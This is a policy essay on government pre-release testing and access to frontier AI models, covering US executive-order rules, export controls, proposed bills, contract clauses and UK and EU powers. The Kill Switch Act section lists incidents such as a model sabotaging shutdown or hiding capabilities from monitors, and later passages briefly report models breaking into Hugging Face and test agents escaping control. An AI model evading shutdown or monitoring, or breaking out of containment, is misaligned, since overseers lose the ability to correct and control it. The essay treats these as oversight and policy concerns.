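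The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies, give the government access to the model, and help choose the "trusted partners" that get early access. Developers cannot easily tell on their own whether a model qualifies, because the benchmark is classified and the government shares its assessments only "as appropriate".

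The government gets access for "up to 30 days" before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that gave two days would still comply with the order. Because the period is tied to the partners' release, which may come well before the public one, agencies could be testing a version that the developer later changes. The order does not require access to end when the partners get the model. The word "other" implies that the government is also a trusted partner, and could perhaps keep using the model.

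The order does not define "access". It could mean use through an API, which is how developers usually give outsiders access, or a copy of the weights, which section 3 neither mentions nor rules out. The order makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, which fit either reading. Insider-risk rules, for example, would be essential for a government building that held the weights, but they also make sense for a tester's login to a version without safeguards. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers. The danger would be far greater if those details included weights.

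Two other provisions limit the order's effect. Section 3 provides that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for new models, which leaves the government's powers under other laws unchanged. Section 5 provides that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court. A developer could not sue under the order if its secrets leaked from an agency, so it needs the same protections in a contract.

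A developer can also decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service lists this as a possible gap, along with a narrow definition of covered models and a review too short to find the risks.

### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that the framework was finished but would not disclose its contents. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, but the framework itself was not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, so the largest developers knew more about the rules than their smaller competitors or Congress did.

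Some details came out after officials met technology companies the next day. According to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), the plan would exempt some models whose weights developers publish. The government can download and test a published model without the developer's permission. But it can do so only after release, when no order can recall the copies, so testing before release matters more for a capable open model than for a closed one.

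CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. A month later, Conner (2026) wrote in the legal publication Lawfare that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had seen it. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. No outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake. The NSA may also have an interest in the outcome, because it uses such models and could gain early access to those it designates.

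The federation proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they do not depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, which the order lacks.

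Outside assessors would take up part of a 30-day test, and they would become custodians if they received the weights. The centres could avoid both problems by checking the benchmark beforehand on older models and then using the developer's API. They are also only partly independent, because they rely on the government for money, though not on the developers. They would therefore probably be better at finding technical errors than at resisting political pressure.

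### Nineteen days of export controls

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the next day that Anthropic had nevertheless disabled both models for all its customers. Anthropic presumably could not separate foreign users from American ones quickly and reliably enough.

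*US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the department gave permission to restore the models on 1 July. For 19 days the government had kept two of the world's most capable models from the public without holding their weights. A legal order to one company was enough, because that company controlled the service.

Brian Egan, a former legal adviser to the National Security Council and the State Department, called the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Egan, 2026). The controls were aimed at foreigners but also cut off Americans' access to the models, including people who used Mythos 5 for cyber defence.

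OpenAI was the next company to hold back a model. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and it shared their names with the government. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that these steps together amount to licensing. OpenAI agreed to the request, but perhaps not freely, because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

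Conner's think tank is on the left, but a writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, which is on the right, reached the same conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026). Their conclusion seems correct for any company that fears similar treatment. In some ways the result is worse than a formal licence, because a developer cannot look up the standard, count on a deadline or appeal. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model, but wants Congress to attach conditions to that power, including public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional vote to override the decision.

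The administration could not have created a mandatory licence through the executive order alone. An article in Just Security, an online law journal, explains that it would have needed an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one. Courts would quickly have blocked a permit system with no plausible basis in statute. Export controls let the government stop a model without openly creating such a system.

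A new licensing law would also raise a question under the First Amendment, which protects speech. American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before publication. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system anyway. The problem is probably most serious for a developer that wants to publish its weights, since suspending an online service looks more like ordinary business regulation.

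### A bill that would compel the weights

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. The bill would create a testing programme in the Energy Department for systems trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Developers would have to take part and provide, on request, "materials and information necessary to carry out the program". Under the bill, these could include the code, training data and weights.

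A developer that refused could not deploy its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. For a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, a year of minimum fines would take less than 4% of that revenue, so the ban on deployment is the stronger threat.

The ban depends only on whether the developer has cooperated. A company that handed over everything, including a copy of the model if the government demanded one, could still deploy a model that did badly in the tests, because the bill does not require a passing result. The department would send the company a report and recommend ways to contain the risks, but the bill would not give it the power to stop the release.

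It also has no clause on how the department must protect the weights, when it must delete them or how a developer could challenge a request. The department would become another custodian of every model it requested, and could accumulate frontier models over the programme's seven years, or longer if Congress renewed it.

MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) welcomes the bill as a foundation for governing advanced AI and as a way for the government to keep up with it. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, works on preventing catastrophes from AI.) Compulsion would solve the problem of developers that decline to take part, but the government could compel the deep remote access described earlier without compelling a transfer. A developer might be able to use the word "necessary" to argue for this, if it could show that testers could do the same work on its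 own servers. Congress could remove the doubt by requiring access to all the model's internals and allowing a transfer only when a court agrees that lesser access would not be enough.

The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee, and Congress has not enacted it. A broader draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn contains sections with the same titles, so the idea could become law through a different bill.

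### A bill that would compel a shutdown

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. Congress on 23 July 2026. The bill leaves the weights with the developer. It applies to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them the previous year.

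Such a company would have to be able to stop its model from running, cut off particular users and shut the whole system down. It would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days. The bill counts four kinds of event:

- someone or something sabotages a lawful shutdown instruction;
- the model does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
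- the model hides a capability or action from a monitoring or shutdown system;
- the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The homeland security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, could determine that an incident had occurred and order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The developer would warn users, confirm that it had complied, and preserve the weights and usage data, which would give investigators the evidence without creating another copy of the weights. Officials would then verify compliance, inspecting the site if necessary.

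The developer would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The developer could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The secretary would have to report each order to Congress. Under these rules, Anthropic would have had a clearer way to challenge the June controls.

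However, the secretary could use this power only after an incident, which would be too late for some dangers. A model's skill at hacking does not count as an incident, so the secretary could not have used the bill to stop Mythos 5 in June. The bill's definition of an incident also excludes events during structured testing. Two days before Lieu introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that Lieu cited this case as a reason for the law. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it. Congress could fix this by excluding only events that stay inside the test environment.

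The bill should also say what happens to copies of a model on closed networks. Anthropic told a court that it had no way to switch off Claude on the Pentagon's systems, and the Pentagon did not want it to have one. A general duty to be able to shut a model down could require such a switch. Exempting government networks and making the agency responsible for shutting down the model would avoid the conflict.

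In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before January, when a new Congress begins and both this bill and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill will lapse unless enacted. House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus on 18 November and will control the House from January, so he will be better placed to reintroduce it.

A third proposal, the *FRONTIER Act*, was introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2026. It would have the Commerce Department license independent private organisations to inspect the largest developers' safety measures. An organisation could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected against catastrophic risks, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This would give inspectors a reason to insist on enough access. The bill also treats theft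 of the weights as a critical safety incident. However, it would limit states' power to regulate developers, and its sponsors were still revising that part in November.

### Clauses for an access agreement

Until Congress acts, the details have to go into contracts. The executive order's list of protections is a reasonable starting point, but each item needs a specific rule. An agreement could include the following clauses:

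1. Location of the weights. "The weights stay at the sites listed in Annex A. Access means the operations listed in Annex B and does not include a copy of the weights, whether encrypted or not." If a classified test does require a copy, a separate annex should name the site, everyone who can obtain the key, and the date of deletion.
2. Permitted users. "Only the people named in Annex C may use the model, and only for the tests in the agreed plan." A presidential memorandum of 5 June told national-security agencies to work with industry to make the best models broadly available to their staff. An agency that wants to use a model in its operations should sign a separate contract, not keep a test account open.
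3. Onward sharing. "The government may give its findings to the agencies in Annex D. It needs the developer's written consent to share access, model outputs or technical details with anyone else, including another government." A contract cannot override freedom-of-information law, but it can require the agency to warn the developer before releasing anything. The Kill Switch Act would exempt companies' nonpublic information from such requests altogether.
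4. Retention. "Accounts close after 30 days. Within 90 days, the government deletes the model's outputs and the developer deletes the test questions, except for records that support a finding or an investigation." Each side should confirm the deletion in writing.
5. Breach notice. "Each party tells the other within 24 hours of suspecting that someone has misused an account, obtained protected information or lost control of a test." The notice should not wait for proof, or take six days, as it did after AISI's July incident.
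6. Consequences of findings. "If the government reports a serious flaw, the developer will not release that version until it has repaired the flaw or a named executive has explained in writing why release is acceptable. The government will answer within five working days." The contract should define a serious flaw before testing begins.

The sixth clause still lets a developer release a model over the government's objection. A government that cannot accept this needs a statute, because a company is unlikely to agree to give up control of its launch dates. In return for the delay, the government could promise to give written reasons before it uses export controls or another power against the same model, except in an emergency. It is unlikely to promise never to use those powers.

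The contract also has to set out remedies for breach. Damages can't recover stolen weights or make a published secret confidential again, so the right to suspend access immediately is more useful to a developer than a claim for damages. If there has been no breach, the developer should have to give 60 days' notice before ending the agreement. Otherwise it could withdraw halfway through a test because the early results looked bad.

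## Access for allied governments and the European Union

Sixty days' notice would protect testers if a developer decided to withdraw access, but not if the developer's government blocked it. British and European officials want assurance about models that American companies build under American law, and the American government can stop those companies from serving foreigners whatever their contracts say. When the export controls of June 2026 cut off access to Anthropic's two most advanced models, the British government asked for an exemption, and the answer was "zero chance", according to Stan (2026) in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*.

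A copy of the weights would protect an ally from losing access, but no ally is likely to get one. The developer would have to accept a custodian outside American jurisdiction, and a US government that has barred foreigners from even using some models would be unlikely to let a company export the weights. Even if Anthropic had given Britain the weights of Mythos Preview in April, Britain would have learned little from them about the model Anthropic released in September.

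### How Britain lost early access and got it back

In April, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reported in May that other European governments wanted similar models for their own security tests. Anthropic later restricted Mythos 5 to selected American organisations but still let AISI test it.

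Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI first. The Financial Times reported that the company had declined to submit the model, although it had given access to similar American bodies. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* adds that this was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, and that British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. OpenAI, however, had just let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release.

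AISI could still use Fable 5.1, the public version of the same underlying model, as an ordinary customer, but Fable 5.1 blocks some of the cyber and biology work that Mythos 5.1 allows. Ticong (2026) points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that AISI also lost the chance to test before launch, when Anthropic could still have changed the safeguards.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg. A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this "has been our policy with every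 new frontier model".

The White House's request is the most likely reason for Anthropic's decision. When it launched Mythos 5.1, the company had said it was working with the US government to give more partners access, including foreign ones. But the reports do not establish that the White House made the request before 1 September. If the policy covered every new model, AISI's early tests of Mythos 5 and Astra must either have come after American tests or been exceptions.

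Anthropic may also have had its own reasons for caution. After AISI lost control of some test agents in July, the company paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened its containment and monitoring. Nobody involved has publicly given this as the reason for withholding Mythos 5.1. If the White House was behind the decision, the officials who suspected protectionism were partly right, because it wanted American agencies to go first. But its stated reason was security, and giving American defenders a head start is a reasonable aim. It is less clear that British testers had to wait for the Americans to finish, because any flaws the British found could have helped defenders in both countries.

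The administration soon withdrew the request, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, after working with developers and the US government. The announcement names no models, so it does not show whether AISI received Mythos 5.1.

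Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, had reportedly lobbied for the change and said he was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models. But when Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country that relies on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

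### The British debate on compulsory testing

AISI has no legal right to test a model before its release. Before the 2024 election, Computer Weekly reported MPs' concern that some developers had not provided models they had promised to share. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, a later government agreed that Britain needed a law on AI and promised to put the institute on a statutory footing. It has not yet done so.

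Narayan has defended the voluntary system several times. In February 2026 he told the Joint Committee on Human Rights inquiry *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) that regulators enforce existing laws after a model's release, while AISI examines models beforehand and helps developers reduce the risks. Baroness Chakrabarti objected that Britain requires prior approval for medicines but not for AI. Narayan thought AI was more like the internet than like medicines.

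On 8 July Narayan told Parliament that AISI already had early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, though he did not rule out a testing law. Less than two months later, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, which weakened his best argument for the voluntary system. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) notes that a testing law would have to specify whether tests cover only the model or also an agent with tools and internet access.

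Pressure for a law grew that autumn. The Joint Committee on Human Rights called for one, along with a new oversight body (Woollacott, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, 2026). On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of legal powers to obtain access to models, verify safety claims independently or halt a model's deployment. The committee also observed that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety.

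The head of the Secret Intelligence Service, Blaise Metreweli, said on 5 December that developers should give independent researchers access to advanced models before commercial release, and compared this to safety checks on aircraft and medicines. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory testing the next day. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he argued that most frontier development takes place in the United States and China, so Britain could lose access to technology it needs for its defence if it legislated alone. The government prefers to seek international safeguards through its 2027 G20 presidency, including a proposed Manchester Compact on AI safety.

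Reynolds's warning is plausible, but a short test on the developer's own servers would probably cost a company much less than leaving the British market. A law might even help a developer resist an informal request like the one in September, because the developer could cite its legal duty to let AISI test the model. The law would help much less against a formal American order. A company facing both would probably obey the order and stop selling the model in Britain.

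A British law would also have been hard to apply directly to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering the model to anyone in Britain. Parliament could require a test as a condition of sale, but it has little power over a model that an American company provides only to Americans.

### What the European Union can demand

The European Union already has much of the power that Britain is debating. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance with the Act. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. It can ask for access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and appoint independent experts to do the testing.

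The Commission's request for access must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the possible fine for refusing. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 93, the Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a developer that refuses.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act does not mention weights. Its phrase "further appropriate technical means" probably covers white-box tests on the developer's machines, and the Commission might argue that it also covers handing over a copy of the weights. The developer could object that remote access is enough, as it could under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. A readable copy would make the Commission and perhaps its outside experts custodians of the weights.

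The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, so it could not use them when European governments were seeking access to Mythos in the spring. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The Commission does not appear to have announced an evaluation under Article 92 yet, so nobody knows how quickly a developer would comply with one, or what it would do if the US government told it to refuse.

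The power also applies only to models on the European market, so it is not a reliable way to test models before release. The Commission might have had trouble demanding Mythos 5.1 itself, but if Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 in Europe, the Commission could argue that access to Fable 5.1 includes the underlying model with its safeguards off. A British law could give AISI the same right, but AISI would get access only after the public version was on sale.

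The EU's code of practice, which developers can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the AI Act, covers some of the period before release. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to give evaluators adequate access, which can include a model's activations and gradients, and versions with few safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

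The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, but allows exceptions, for example when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when the developer cannot find anyone qualified. The developer chooses the evaluators and reports to the Commission, so a European government that wants a model tested on its own questions still needs a separate arrangement.

### Options for a smaller state

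A state without a frontier developer or a large market can still get some assurance. The table assumes a full test team has 20 people and counts people with elevated access, meaning those who can use a version of the model without safeguards.

| Option | What the state gets | People added with elevated access | Does it add a custodian? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral agreement | Its own tests, for as long as the other government allows them | About 20 | No, if the model stays on the developer's servers |
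| Joint testing | A say in the tests and a view of the detailed results | One or two from each visiting country | No, on the same condition |
| Shared results | Another government's findings | None | No |
| Legal conditions on market entry | A right to test models sold there | About 20 | No, unless the law requires a transfer of the weights |

Ten countries could each send their own team of 20 without adding any custodians, but if each person has a 0.1% chance of losing or misusing a login, as in the earlier example, the chance of at least one failure would be 18%. If one country instead supplied the team of 20 and each of the other nine added one specialist, the chance would fall to 2.9%.

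A bilateral agreement has to bind the other government as well as the developer. Britain could agree to let American agencies test first in return for a guaranteed testing period of its own before public release. Naming AISI as a "trusted partner" under Executive Order 14409 would be one way to do this, since AISI could then start when the American period ends. AISI may need American approval anyway. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* relays a CNBC report that the American government now has to approve Anthropic's and OpenAI's lists of partners for restricted models, although the White House calls participation voluntary. The agreement should also require written notice and reasons before either government blocks a test.

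Joint testing suits a country that has a few good specialists but cannot afford its own institute. The American and British institutes published joint tests of two models in 2024. A third country could join such tests and add questions in its own language or about its own infrastructure, but only if it were invited. If the developer or the American government ended the test, every country on the team would lose access at once.

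Sharing results doesn't require giving anyone else access to the model, but the receiving state has to trust tests it did not see. A finding that a model poses little danger to American networks may be weak evidence about the danger to a hospital system in another country. The state could send its own questions for the American or British team to run. If the questions are secret, it could use a hardware enclave, as Singapore did when it tested a Google model.

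If a small state sets its own conditions on market entry, a developer may decide that the customers there are not worth the trouble, which is the problem Reynolds described. If ten states instead required the same test and accepted the results of one joint team, the developer would deal with 29 testers instead of 200, and it would lose ten markets instead of one if it refused. The Manchester Compact could include such an arrangement, since the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants an agreement that covers technical standards and independent verification. Washington could still forbid American companies to take part, but it would have to refuse ten governments at once.
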